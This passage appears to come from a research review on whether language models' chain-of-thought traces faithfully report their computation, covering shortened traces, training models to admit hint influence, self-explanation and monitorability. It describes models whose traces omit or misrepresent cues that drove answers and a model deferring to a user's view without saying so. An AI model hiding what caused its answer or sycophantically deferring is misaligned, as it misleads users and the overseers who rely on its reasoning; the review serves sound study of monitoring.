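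An editor can also change a trace without trying to explain anything, as when Yang and colleagues had a larger model condense a small student's drafts. They then trained the student to match the larger model's probabilities at every token of the condensed text, and compared this with other ways of dividing the work:

| Who drafted the trace | Who condensed it | Average accuracy (best of four tries) | Average tokens |
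|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 68.2 | 8,200 |
| Larger model | Nobody | 70.3 | 10,600 |
| Larger model | Larger model | 69.8 | 9,900 |
| Student | Nobody | 70.5 | 11,800 |
| Student | Student | 70.5 | 7,900 |
| Student | Larger model | 71.3 | 6,100 |

Accuracy differs little, but the traces are much shorter. The experiments did not test faithfulness, and the results fit two explanations. The editor may have removed steps that never affected the answer, of which Scalena and colleagues found many. Or the student may have learned to do some steps internally that it used to write down, in which case the trace now leaves out part of the computation.

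The best evidence on whether short traces are less faithful comes from training without an editor. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on the student's own samples, with three ways of discouraging long traces. They measured faithfulness by how much a trace improved other models' predictions of the student's answers to similar cases, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Faithfulness, measured this way, fell in 11 of 15 settings.

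Most of the loss in faithfulness came from the answers rather than the traces. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked the trained models the same question repeatedly, the answers varied more, and no explanation can predict a random answer. For example, before training, one model decided whether a patient had diabetes almost entirely by glucose level. After training, its traces still presented glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose level, and its faithfulness score on the task fell from 77 to 12. Training shortened another model's traces by 65%, yet its score rose slightly, so shorter traces are not necessarily less faithful.

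Monitorability declined less. Traces shortened by up to 70% still showed when a user's views had swayed the answer. Misleading cues in medical questions became much harder to detect only at the tightest length limit, where one model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some of the shortened traces omitted the cue, while others presented it, for example a colleague's opinion, as confirming a clinical argument when it had caused the answer.

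### Reporting a computation or imitating a report

Training on edited admissions might teach a student to detect what influenced its answer, or it might teach the student what an admission looks like and when one is expected. The second is a real possibility because the editor has little information about the student's computation beyond the fact that removing the cue changes the answer. It has to invent the rest of the explanation. In verbalisation fine-tuning, most of the edited trace comes from reasoning that the model wrote for a different prompt. Hase and Potts's rewriter is a copy of the student, but replacing it with the simulator made little difference, so the useful information must have come from the experiment and not from any self-knowledge in the copy.

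The editor's knowledge is also hidden information in the sense of the theoretical argument, because the student is never shown how it would have answered without the cue. If nothing in the student's own processing carried that information, it could at best report the cue's influence at some average rate, whether or not the cue had mattered.

The results rule this out. They also count against the slightly better strategy of reporting the cue's influence whenever the answer matches the cue. A fifth of the cues in Hase and Potts's data point to the right answer, which the student would usually have chosen without the cue. A student that reported the cue's influence in all these cases would have a false-alarm rate well over 10%, but the actual rate on SNLI stayed below 3%.

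A third strategy is harder to rule out. The student may have learned to name the cue when its answer matches the cue but looks wrong on the merits. Its reports would then be mostly true, but any well-informed observer could infer the same thing from the question and the answer. The strategy would fail when a cue decides a close question, where neither answer looks wrong and a reader is least likely to notice the influence unaided.

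Tests on new kinds of cue don't settle this, because all three strategies could transfer to a new hint that names an option. The failures to transfer are more informative. Training on cues did not help with freely altered questions, and training on freely altered questions did not help with cues. Hase and Potts also tried moving the cue to the altered question, so that the student had to anticipate a hint it had not seen. The student guessed which hint to discuss. These students seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence, with little sign of a general ability to explain themselves.

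Some evidence suggests that the training draws out some knowledge the model already had. When Hase and Potts described the simulation test in the prompt, the large Qwen3 model's score rose by 11 points without any training, compared with about 36 points after training.

An admission can also become true because the model changes to fit it. One of Hase and Potts's questions asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and the user suggests that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b wrote that the offence was minor and agreed with the user. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was wrong, added that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before. The model may always have deferred without saying so. Or it may have learned to write out its own view first and then read the decision to defer from its trace. A monitor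 would benefit either way, but only the first explanation would mean that the model had learned to report its original computation. Deleting the sentence about deferring and having the model answer again would show whether the answer now depends on that sentence. The main results on hints come from reading traces, not from altering them.

### Whether a model can explain itself better than another model can

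If a student has access to facts about its own computation that outsiders lack, it would be the best editor of its own traces. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, call this *privileged access* and tested it by training models to predict the results of experiments on a fixed copy of Qwen3-8B. One experiment removed a hint from a question, and another replaced some of the copy's internal activations with ones from a different sentence. The explainer had to predict whether the output would change, and to what:

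| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Both trained explainers learned from experimental results, and the model explaining its own copy did considerably better. But before training, the model explained its copy very poorly, so a developer can't get an accurate account just by asking a student to rewrite its trace honestly. The advantage may also come more from the explainer being similar to the model it explains than from being the same model. On a related task, describing what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse. And since training changes the explainer but not the copy, the explainer learns to describe the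 model as it was before training. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against experiments when the stakes are high.

At least one result is evidence against privileged access. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models were no better at predicting the randomness setting used to sample their own text than the setting used for other models' text. Apparent introspection may therefore be general reasoning about how language models behave.

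*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method an editor could use to find influences that nobody planted. One model looks for odd behaviour in another model's replies to ordinary requests, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused it. Training models to predict the results of such experiments also improved their predictions about planted hints, which were not part of that training.

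Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model three tools that translate the model's activations into words or labelled features, but none of them helped it predict which edits would change the behaviour. For now, an editor who wants to know what drove an answer has to rerun the model on altered prompts, which costs about one or two dollars per behaviour. These reruns identify an influence on the answer, but not the steps by which it led to the answer.
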